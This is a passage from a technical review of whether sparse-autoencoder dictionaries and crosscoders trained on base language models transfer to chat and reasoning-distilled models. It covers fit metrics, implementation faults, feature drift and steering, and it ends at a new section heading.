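The chat model's own dictionary recovered 99.01%, a difference of only 0.16 percentage points, but almost any dictionary scores well on this scale. Zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10.37, which is what a model would get by guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, so even a rough reconstruction recovers most of the loss. A dictionary that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.57 would still score 90%, although the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens would fall by more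 than half.

The other measurements show the gap between the two dictionaries more clearly. The base dictionary adds 0.10 to the loss, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own dictionary. It also uses a quarter more features and leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8%. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the zero baseline very unrealistic for the residual stream.

Qwen's results are odder because the base dictionary increases the chat model's loss less than the chat model's own dictionary does, yet explains 17 percentage points less variance. Which dictionary appears to fit better therefore depends on whether a researcher reports loss or explained variance.

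The base dictionary failed completely on Gemma's chat model. The loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12, and the dictionary used more than three times as many features as the chat model's own. The chat dictionary did even worse on the base model, with nearly 7,000 features active per token. Kissane and colleagues attribute these failures to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two models.

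### The activations they left out

All of these figures exclude unusually large activations. Kissane and colleagues set a cutoff for each model and dropped the activations above it, which came from less than 1% of tokens. For Mistral-7B Instruct, 53% of the dropped activations came from the start-of-text token and 46% from newlines. For Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat, 29% came from start-of-text tokens, and the rest were all within the first ten positions.

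Putting the excluded tokens back sharply lowers variance explained. On Mistral's chat model, the base dictionary's variance explained drops from 60.9% to 32.2%, while its loss recovered only falls from 98.85% to 98.38%. On Qwen's chat model, variance explained drops from 59.2% to −160.2%. About one token in 500 causes these drops, because squared error gives a few very large vectors enormous weight. Researchers should therefore report the score with and without these tokens and state the cutoff.

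Brief extra training fixes most of the problem. Kissane and colleagues trained the base Mistral dictionary further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. With the large activations included, the retrained dictionary explained 65.4% of the variance, close to the 69.4% of the chat model's own dictionary, and used fewer features. They did not check whether its features were still as easy to interpret. This matters when comparing proxies because feature 825 may no longer mean the same thing.

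### Code and mathematics fine-tunes

A follow-up project tried the same idea on models with more specialised training. It applied a base Mistral-7B dictionary to MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which had further training on mathematics problems, and a base Gemma-2b dictionary to a version that had been instruction-tuned and then trained on Python code.

The Mistral dictionary still worked on the mathematics model, where it raised the loss by 0.16, from 1.94 to 2.10, and explained 58% of the variance. The Gemma dictionary failed again. It raised the loss by 0.51 on the base model but by 4.21 on the code model, and the variance explained fell from 0.97 to −10.27 (1 is perfect).

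The project also correlated each feature's activity in the base model with its activity in the fine-tuned model over the same text. The average correlation was 0.958 in a sample of 1,000 ordinary Mistral features. For Gemma it was only 0.39, but about one feature in ten still scored above 0.8, so some features may survive even when the dictionary as a whole no longer reconstructs the model. The project's write-up warns that this could be noise, and nobody checked by hand whether the surviving features still meant the same thing.

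A second comparison in the project measured how much each feature direction raises or lowers the likelihood of each next token. These effects correlated at 0.952 between the two Gemma models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The directions come from the same dictionary in both cases, so only the final step that turns activations into token predictions can differ. The high correlation mostly shows that fine-tuning barely changed that step.

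With Gemma, a poor dictionary fit could also be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning. On the base model, 48.1% of the dictionary's features never activated, compared with only 0.1% on the code model, so code training might appear to have switched on about half the dictionary. But in a sample of 100 features that activated only on the code model, none had an activation above 1.1, and according to the project, these features activate only very slightly.

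The same risk applies to any study that uses a fixed dictionary throughout training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) encodes every checkpoint of a training run with one dictionary and measures how much each feature's average activation changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defends using a fixed dictionary on the ground that any change in its output must come from the model. That is true, but the change may reflect a general loss of fit rather than a change in what the feature's label describes. Measuring fit at every checkpoint would help distinguish these two cases.

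### Warning signs before running the dictionary

The follow-up project suggests comparing the two models' activations directly as a first test, which takes little compute. The cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations was close to 1 for Mistral and averaged 0.66 for Gemma. Two pairs of models are too few to set a cutoff. Tsatsos's distilled models fall between them, at 0.79 to 0.96.

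Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, brought CKA down to 0.40. The paper's SAE comparison also found that the features had changed substantially. A low CKA is a good reason to distrust a base dictionary, but a high CKA is weaker reassurance because the measure ignores rotation. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, CKA would still be 1.0, but the directions in the old dictionary would no longer match the model's features.

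The distance between two models' weights doesn't determine whether a dictionary trained on one fits the other. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to zero and found that dictionaries trained on the original models worked almost as well on the pruned models as new ones. Their pruning method removes the weights that matter least to the activations, whereas fine-tuning may change the ones that matter most. A large weight distance is still a reason to test the dictionary carefully.

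A dictionary's fit can also vary by layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained dictionaries on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text rather than writing from left to right. On the instruction-tuned model, the two sets of dictionaries performed almost identically at five of the depths tested, but the base dictionary did not transfer at the deepest layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports its scores as averages over all layers, which could hide such a failure.

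A dictionary that scores well on the whole activation may still poorly reconstruct the part that fine-tuning added. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) isolates that part for Gemma models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. When the base dictionary was used to reconstruct the added part alone, the error was larger than the signal at every layer tested, up to 1.49 times its size. This is a harsh test, since the dictionary wasn't trained on isolated differences. But the concern is still valid, because if fine-tuning accounts for 5% of an activation's variance and the dictionary misses 30%, the missing part could contain the whole change.

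### Reasoning models and long transcripts

Few published results measure how well dictionaries trained on base models fit reasoning-distilled models. The results above come from chat models and short web text, so applying them here assumes that they also hold for models that are trained differently and write thousands of tokens at a time.

The closest thing to a test on reasoning text is a smaller experiment by Kissane and colleagues. They gave Mistral-7B Instruct about 50 instructions and measured both dictionaries on the answers it wrote:

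| Text | Chat model's own dictionary | Base dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 69.2% of variance | 60.9% of variance |
| The model's own answers | 54.4% of variance | 49.7% of variance |

The chat model's own dictionary lost 15 percentage points when the text changed. Using the base dictionary instead lowered the result by 8 points on the Pile and 5 on the answers, so unfamiliar text had a larger effect here than an unfamiliar model. Llama Scope therefore needs to be checked on reasoning transcripts even when the team uses it on its own base model.

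Loss recovered makes a dictionary look especially good on text that the model wrote itself. Mistral's loss on its own answers was 0.16, because it always picked its most likely next token. The base dictionary raised the loss to 0.49, about three times as much, but loss recovered was still 97.4%. Reasoning transcripts scored by the model that wrote them would probably have the same problem, so it is better to report the loss increase.

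How well a dictionary fits also depends on its training text, even when the model stays the same. The dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), trained on text from a single domain, explain about 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same models. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* trained separate dictionaries for the distilled Qwen model's answers with written reasoning (108 million tokens) and without it (65 million tokens). The reasoning sequences were 1,024 tokens long.

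*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of mathematical reasoning problems, and found that mainly a small subset of features at layer 25 shifted. This is mildly encouraging, because a base dictionary is more likely to fit if most features stay the same. But the model was already instruction-tuned before this training, and a much larger distillation might shift more features.

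The team can fill part of this gap itself using OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* release, which has three versions of the Llama Scope R1 dictionaries, each named for its training mix: 800 million tokens of web text, 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, or 400 million of each. The team could run all three, plus the base model's Llama Scope, on both web text and the subject's transcripts. On web text, a difference between the base dictionary and the web-trained one would mostly reflect distillation. On the transcripts, a difference between the web-trained and mathematics-trained versions would reflect their training text. The base suite also used different training settings from the others, so a small difference between it and the web-trained version would be weak evidence of an effect from distillation.

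The team should also check how well the dictionary fits long transcripts. The mixed-text dictionary that Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* page lists for layer 23 has a context length of 1,024 tokens. In an 8,000-token transcript, about seven-eighths of the text lies beyond that, possibly including most of the self-corrections. The team should score early and late positions separately, and score the tokens just before each "Wait" as a group, because its claim depends on those tokens.

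Scores from other reasoning dictionaries may not be a fair comparison. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* trains its dictionaries on activations averaged over each of about 430,000 sentences. Averaging removes much of the variation between tokens, so the variance these dictionaries explain can't be compared with a per-token figure.

### Faults that look like a poor fit

Before attributing a bad score to fine-tuning, a researcher should run the dictionary on the model it was trained for and try to reproduce the published numbers. If they don't match, the problem is probably in the code.

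In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) document several such faults in the suite the team would use. They applied Llama Scope's layer-15 dictionary to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The dictionary expects activations scaled to an average length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, and it uses JumpReLU, which sets any feature below a threshold (here 0.3555) to zero. Their version of the SAELens software applied neither step automatically. They also had to exclude the start token when computing the scale, because its activation is abnormally large. Skipping any of these steps produced degenerate features.

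A wrong layer is harder to notice because it can improve the score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a Qwen-Scope dictionary for the Qwen3-1.7B base model to the instruction-tuned version. In an early check, the dictionary explained 0.82 of the variance, but the check used the output of block 23 and the dictionary was for block 27. At the correct block, the score was 0.50. The mistake is easy to make because Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embedding, so entry 24 is the output of block 23. The final entry, 28, is also wrong because it has already been normalised. Block 27 is the model's last, and *DLM-Scope*'s result suggests that the deepest layer may be hard to transfer anyway. Comparing the 0.50 with the base model's score at the same block would show how much of the shortfall comes from fine-tuning.

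Chat templates can cause errors whether a dictionary was trained with or without them. A dictionary trained on plain text was not trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. *From Outcome to Representation* trained its dictionary on text wrapped in a template, so that dictionary may fit plain text poorly. In both cases, the errors should cluster around the turn markers.

| Fault | How it usually shows | How to check |
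|---|---|---|
| Missing normalisation | Far too many or too few active features, on the base model too | Compare average activation length with the expected value |
| Missing threshold | Many faint features and a high $L_0$ | Compare $L_0$ with the published figure |
| Wrong layer | Sometimes a bad score, sometimes a good one | Read the declared location and run neighbouring layers |
| Start tokens included | Variance explained collapses but loss recovered barely moves | Rescore without the first few positions |
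| Template mismatch | Errors concentrated near turn markers | Score the template, prompt and response separately |

Loss recovered can also exceed 100%, when the model predicts the text better from the reconstruction than from its own activations. *ScopeSAE* reports such an effect as new, but Kissane and colleagues had already recorded scores of 100.9% and 104% on user prompts. They explain that chat models don't learn to predict the user's words during instruction tuning, which makes the loss on prompts hard to interpret. A score above 100% on a prompt therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is unusually good.

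### Better reconstruction and better results

A better fit does not always make the features more useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that use dictionary features to recognise AI-written text. It compares the standard Gemma Scope dictionaries with versions trained further to reconstruct the same base model's activations on text from the task. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the extra training raised the share of AI text detected from 81.8% to 89.1% on the test set of COLING, a collection of human and AI writing, but the share fell from 86.4% to 85.5% on RAID, another such collection.

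The extra training helped on both collections when Dugan and colleagues kept only features with accurate written descriptions. Detection rose from 61.3% to 89.2% on COLING and from 78.6% to 84.4% on RAID. Interpretability researchers rely on those descriptions, so the filtered result is a better argument for adapting a dictionary than the unfiltered one.

A dictionary with a mediocre fit can also contain useful features. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the dictionary explained only half the variance at the correct block, but intervening on the selected features there flipped the model's response in all 30 cases tested. The paper treats that result as better validation than the reconstruction score. The result is good evidence that those directions can affect the model, but it doesn't validate the rest of the dictionary.

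A dictionary with excellent scores can still mislead. Gupte and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S activates on most such words but not on a few, because more specific features activate on those instead. Reconstruction doesn't get worse, since the specific features supply what is missing. For the same reason, an "uncertainty" feature could fail to activate before some of the subject's corrections, and the team would wrongly count those as corrections made without uncertainty.

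## What each proxy can hide

A dictionary can fit both proxies well even though the subject works differently from either. Fine-tuning may have given the subject a feature its base model lacks, changed when an existing feature is active, or changed how the layers use the same features. The distilled model had its own fine-tuning, so it may have behaviors the subject never learned. The team with the private Llama subject can't tell which of these happened, but each would look different if the developer gave them access to the model's internals.

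### Features that appear only after reasoning training

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* makes the clearest claim that reasoning training creates new features. It studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled model in the team's own pair. The researchers first picked ten words that appear much more often in DeepSeek-R1's writing than in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". These words seem to matter to the distilled model's performance. When the researchers banned them, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 53.3% to 20%. Banning the same number of random words only lowered it to 48.6%.

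They then trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 19 and ranked the features by a measure called ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(\neg R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg R)}$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three after it, and $\mu_i(\neg R)$ is its average strength everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share of total activity. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is low for a feature that responds to only one or two of the words. The exponent $\alpha$, set to 0.7, controls how much $H_i$ affects the score. The researchers examined the top 200 features by hand and judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Some of the 46 may detect only the words themselves, which is the problem Ma and Liang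 tested for.

To test whether the base model already had these features, the researchers trained a dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B and web text. They then continued its training after changing the text, the model or both. They counted a feature as present if any direction in the resulting dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
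| Base | Web text | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning text | 4% |
| Distilled | Web text | 0% |
| Distilled | Reasoning text | 60% if the text changed first, 51% if the model did |

The paper concludes that most of these features emerge only after reasoning fine-tuning, but its result for the distilled model on web text weakens that conclusion. The researchers found the features in the distilled model, yet a dictionary trained on that model's web-text activations contained none of them. A dictionary can therefore miss features that its training text rarely activates. This makes the base model's 0% on web text very weak evidence that it lacks the features. The useful comparison is on reasoning text, where the figures are 4% for the base model and 51–60% for the distilled model.

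That gap is large, but some of it may come from the method. The dictionaries that scored 51–60% had two rounds of extra training, while the one that scored 4% had one. The paper also acknowledges that a fixed cosine threshold can miss a feature whose direction rotated during fine-tuning. Matching directions between dictionaries is unreliable even when the model hasn't changed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* cites earlier research in which large SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. The gap therefore supports the narrower claim that the base model doesn't represent these things along the same prominent directions when it reads reasoning text.

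Baek and Tegmark avoided this matching problem by training one crosscoder on both models of each pair. They used three Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, took activations from halfway through each model, and trained on 400 million tokens, half of them from reasoning datasets and half from general text. They then scored each feature by the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\,\text{distilled}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\,\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\,\text{distilled}} \rVert_1}$$

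The normalised relative norm (NRN) is 0 for a feature that belongs only to the base model, 0.5 for one that the models share equally and 1 for one that belongs only to the distilled model. The number of features fell exponentially from 0.5 towards 0 and 1. The features nearest 1 included features for self-correction and for checking that an answer is right. The average NRN was noticeably higher for the 14-billion-parameter pair, so larger distilled models may have more features of their own.

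A crosscoder can label a feature as new to the chat model when the base model also has it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces this error to the usual training loss, which penalises each feature by its strength times the combined length of its decoder vectors. If a feature matters less to the base model than to the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base vector to zero. The crosscoder may also reconstruct the same concept in the base model from a different combination of features, because the penalty is the same as for one shared feature.

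Minder and colleagues check for this by taking the feature's chat-model direction and finding the multiplier $\beta$ that makes it fit each model's activations best:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a $\nu$ near 1 means it is equally present in both models. A crosscoder trained with the usual loss on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch, without penalising length, made few such errors. Baek and Tegmark used the usual loss, so some of their "distilled-only" features probably exist in the base model too. They also failed to make the base model correct itself by steering, which is better evidence that it lacks a working version of the self-correction feature.

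If the developer examined the subject's internals, it could train a dictionary on the subject's activations over transcripts the subject generated, then calculate $\nu$ against the base model on the same text. A new feature should score near 0, and the base model's dictionary should have unusually large errors at the tokens where that feature is active. Minder and colleagues leave open whether $\nu$ works as well with ordinary SAEs as with crosscoders.

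### Features that persist but drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate. They tested six base models and their chat versions: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B parameters), Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.1 (8B), and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They trained dictionaries on each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, kept the 100 strongest for each token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

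The base models' dictionaries transferred fairly well to the chat models. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the fraction of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. The base dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained directly on the chat models. They lost very little on the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

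A base dictionary might transfer simply because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models of each pair on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle one and 12.7% at the late one. On these tokens they calculated an explained ratio (ER) and an intersection ratio (IR):

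$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation, and $A$ is the set of features active on the token. An ER below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation is. A low IR means the two models activate different features on the same token. ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat models use the base model's features but activate them in different places.

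Because each dictionary keeps 100 features per token, the IR can be converted into a count. If the two models share $m$ active features, then

$$\text{IR} = \frac{m}{200 - m}$$

An IR of 0.1 therefore means that about 18 of the 100 features are the same, and an IR of 0.5 means about 67.

Some of this turnover could be noise from the dictionary. Because only the 100 strongest features are kept, a tiny change in the activation can replace the 100th with the 101st, which lowers the IR as much as replacing the strongest feature would. Two features with nearly the same meaning can also trade places. Galichin and colleagues also selected the tokens where the activations differ most, so they were likely to find less overlap there than elsewhere. They don't report the natural baseline, which is how much overlap would remain after a random change of the same size. A researcher could measure it by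 adding random vectors to the base activations, each as long as the actual difference between the models, and recalculating the IR. If random changes also gave an IR of 0.3, an IR of 0.3 between the models would not be evidence of drift.

An ER below 1 is also easier to get than it looks. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of $2(1 - 0.9) = 20\%$ of their squared length, and the vectors for the selected tokens differ by more than that. Any dictionary whose squared error is below 20% will therefore get an ER below 1. Such a score confirms that the dictionary fits these tokens reasonably well, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning created no new features.

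In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 base-dictionary features whose activity increased most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. The lists shared only 5 features, though that is far more than the 0.06 or so that two random lists of 64 from a dictionary this size would share on average. The features on the chat model's list also approximated the chat model's refusal direction better, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 compared with 0.34 for those on the base model's list. Interventions confirmed that the features on the chat model's list have a causal role in refusal, while those on the base model's list had a much weaker effect.

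This is good evidence that some of the base model's features took on a new role. But a cosine of 0.51 means the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be new or spread over many other old features. The two lists also came from different prompt formats. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model, which has no template, at a line break. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features in their better crosscoder activate mainly on template tokens, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the format.

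Drift would make it easy for the team to dismiss the right feature. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B has a feature for hedging phrases, and fine-tuning changed it so that in the subject it also activates before corrections. When the team ran the base model on the subject's transcripts, the feature would be inactive before corrections, and the team would rule it out. If the developer gave the team access to the subject's activations, the base dictionary would still reconstruct them well, but the feature's strongest examples would come from different passages in the two models.

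### The same features, processed differently

A feature can remain active in the same places while the layers start to do something different with it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied this kind of change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its DeepSeek distillation. They put the base model's MLP blocks into the distilled model. Then, at each layer, they trained a small sparse network $T$, which they call a transcoder adapter, to make up the difference:

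$$\text{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

The adapter has 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers. They resemble SAE features, but each one represents a change in what the MLP does rather than part of an activation.

Hu and colleagues also tested the hybrid without an adapter, using only the distilled model's attention blocks and the base model's MLPs. It showed little sign of reasoning. Its most likely next token differed from the distilled model's on 28.5% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the base model and 9.2–13.6% for the hybrids with adapters. The adapters also restored the long answers and typically 50–90% of the accuracy gained through distillation. So the changes outside the MLPs aren't enough to produce the reasoning. They may still be necessary, because every adapter was tested with the distilled model's attention blocks.

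The study then looked at what makes the model write "Wait", which is what the team wants to know. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction to adapter features that directly promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and to others that are active on formatting tokens in the prompt. They found no meaningful contribution from the answer itself, and no adapter features for uncertainty or checking.

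These two kinds make up only 5,623 of the roughly 229,000 adapter features. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. The hybrid almost never wrote the word, but adding both kinds to it raised the frequency to 8.2. Adding either kind alone raised it to at most 1.5.

This counts against the idea that training created an uncertainty feature that drives the corrections, but the base model may already have had one. The features that promote "wait" seem to rely mainly on representations from the base model, and the method treats the base model's computation as background, so such a feature could contribute to the prediction without appearing in the trace. The result also comes from a single Qwen pair, and nobody has shown that the Llama pair works the same way.

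With access to the subject's weights, the developer could feed the same activation into the same layer of the subject and the base model. A dictionary would give identical readings for the input, but the outputs would differ. The developer could also swap in the base model's MLP blocks one layer at a time and see which swap makes the corrections disappear. A change in one layer's processing alters the activations in all later layers, where it can look like drift or a new feature. The team should therefore compare the proxies at several layers before deciding what kind of change it has found.

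### Habits from the distilled model's teacher

The distilled model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the features that separate it from the base model may reflect R1's style, prompt format or subject matter. Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of their adapter features by the text that activates them. About 48% related to ordinary language, 37% to technical content and only 8.6% to distinctive reasoning behaviour, so labelling every difference between the two proxies as "reasoning" would be wrong in most cases.

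In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the team's own Llama pair. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 and collected reasoning transcripts that stop just before the model writes "wait". For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the probability of "wait". They then examined the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

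None of the 50 features that promote "wait" belonged only to the base model. More of the distilled-only features were among the 50 that suppress "wait" than among the 50 that promote it, which suggests that distillation also taught the model when to continue without correcting itself. Troitskii and colleagues advise caution about this classification of features by model because they trained their crosscoder with the loss that Minder and colleagues criticise.

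Amplifying features that promote "wait" often made the model repeat the word over and over. Amplifying some features that suppress it made the model start again, express uncertainty or move to its conclusion. The detailed examples all continue the same problem, about finding three primes that add up to 100. Troitskii and colleagues also steered four features on 100 problems from MATH-500. The answers became 21–45% longer, but accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth.

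The extra hesitation made answers longer without making them better. In the Qwen pair, Hu and colleagues found that removing the hesitation features cut response length by more than half and left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. Some of the distilled models' hesitation may therefore be a habit copied from R1, but probably not all of it, because removing the features lowered accuracy on the hardest benchmark, AIME 2025, from 26% to 20%. A private developer who rewarded short, correct answers might have produced a model that writes "Wait" more selectively and for different reasons.

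Comparing one base model with one distilled model can't separate a general reasoning feature from a pattern specific to R1, because both would appear as differences. Studying models trained in other ways helps somewhat. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* also trained a dictionary on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and found features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection that resembled those in the DeepSeek distillation. The paper takes this as evidence that such features emerge across model families. However, both models are named after Llama-3.1, and a researcher would need to check where Nemotron's reasoning training data came from before treating it as an independent case.

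*Base Models Know How to Reason* shows how much the training recipe can matter. Steering the base model closed about 76% of the performance gap on average for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distillation, but its table gives about 8% for the four distilled models alone and reaches 11% only with QwQ-32B, which had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. For the team's Llama pair, steering the base model towards the distilled model's behaviours did nothing useful, closing −3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5% of the gap on three mathematics benchmarks.

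The distilled model could therefore be misleading if the subject learned by reinforcement learning alone. QwQ-32B, at about 20%, was closer to the distilled models, so this may not apply to a subject with mixed training. The paper also says that steering may have failed for distilled models because its method of finding steering vectors wasn't good enough.

If the team had access to the subject's activations, it could check whether the distilled model's feature directions are active before the subject's own corrections. A direction that is active in the distilled model but inactive in the subject on the same text probably comes from DeepSeek's training recipe, although the subject could also represent the same feature along a different direction. The team can run a weaker test without the subject by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on another teacher's reasoning text. A feature that appears in both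 distilled models is less likely to be specific to R1.

### New features or reused ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training creates new features or reuses existing ones, and Andrey Galichin is the first author of a paper on each side. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* and *Feature Drift* both appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026. One studies reasoning distillation and the other chat training, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Their methods also tend to favor opposite answers.

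*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) trains crosscoders on models before and after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text, and concludes that fine-tuning repurposes features the two models share and suppresses some that only the base model used. When the researchers blocked training from changing the shared features, the model didn't learn to reason at all. Blocking changes to the base-only features didn't prevent it from learning. This shows that reasoning depends on shared features, but most features are shared, so blocking them may leave little for training to change. Ward and colleagues also report reuse, tracing backtracking to a direction that the base model already has.

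| Study | How it compares the models | Its answer | How the method could favour that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* | Matches directions between dictionaries | New | It counts every failed match as an absence |
| Baek and Tegmark | Crosscoder with the usual loss | Mostly shared, some new | The loss can hide a feature's base version |
| Galichin and colleagues | Base dictionary on chat models | Reused | The dictionary contains only base features |
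| *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* | Crosscoder and blocked training | Reused | Blocking shared features may block most learning |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | Steers the base model | Reused after reinforcement learning, new after distillation | It counts failed steering as a new mechanism |

Even a better crosscoder can mistake an old feature for a new one. Suppose the base and distilled models both have an uncertainty feature, but it is active before a correction only in the distilled model. Because the crosscoder uses the same strength for a feature in both models, it may need a separate entry, with a base vector near zero, to represent this difference. That entry will look like a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that activates in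 new places.

The training method probably explains more of the disagreement than either position accounts for. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly, and steering works on the resulting models. Both findings suggest that these models reuse the base model's features. Distillation changes the weights more, and distilled models are harder to steer. A reasonable starting assumption is therefore that a model trained with reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing features, while one trained on another model's text also has some new ones, but this relies heavily on one steering study of nine pairs.

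The team can test a disputed feature directly on its public pair by calculating $\nu$ on reasoning text and then steering the base model with the feature's direction:

- If $\nu$ is near 1 and steering works, the base model already had the feature and could use it.
- If $\nu$ is near 1 and steering fails, the base model has the direction, but distillation may have changed what the layers do with it.
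- If $\nu$ is near 0 and steering fails, the feature is probably new.

The team would need to try several layers and steering strengths before it counted a failure.

### What neither proxy contains

Some features may come entirely from the subject's private training. For example, the developer might have rewarded the model for checking its arithmetic with an in-house tool, and the model might have learned to write "Wait" just before calling it. Neither Llama-3.1-8B nor its DeepSeek distillation had that training, so neither is likely to have a feature for calling the tool. The team could find the same uncertainty feature in both proxies and still have the wrong explanation for the subject's corrections.

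With access to the subject, the developer could look for features with $\nu$ near 0 against both proxies, but even this could miss a lot. Minder and colleagues had full access to both Gemma models, yet over whole responses, the part of the activations that their crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part they did reconstruct.

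Without access, the team can still look for places where private training affected the text. It can run both proxies over the subject's transcripts and record the probability each one gives to the tokens the subject wrote. If both give "Wait" a very low probability where the subject corrects itself, they are poor guides to that behaviour. A high probability would be only mildly reassuring, because the proxies could predict the word through different mechanisms from the subject's. The check also can't detect a feature that didn't affect the transcripts the team has.

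## Moving a probe or a steering direction between models

Suppose the team has a direction from Llama-3.1-8B that marks upcoming self-corrections, and the developer agrees to try it on the private model. The developer can use it as a probe to test whether it still detects upcoming self-corrections, or steer with it to test whether it still controls them. A direction can pass either test and fail the other.

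Reading depends only on the activations at one layer. Control also depends on what the later layers do with them. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along a unit direction $d$, the change in the log-odds of a behaviour is roughly

$$\Delta\,\text{log-odds} \approx \alpha\, g^\top d$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the later layers respond to a change in each coordinate. Fine-tuning can leave the activations at layer 10 almost unchanged and still change the weights of the layers above, and therefore $g$. A probe at layer 10 can't detect that.

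### Reading harmful requests in four model families

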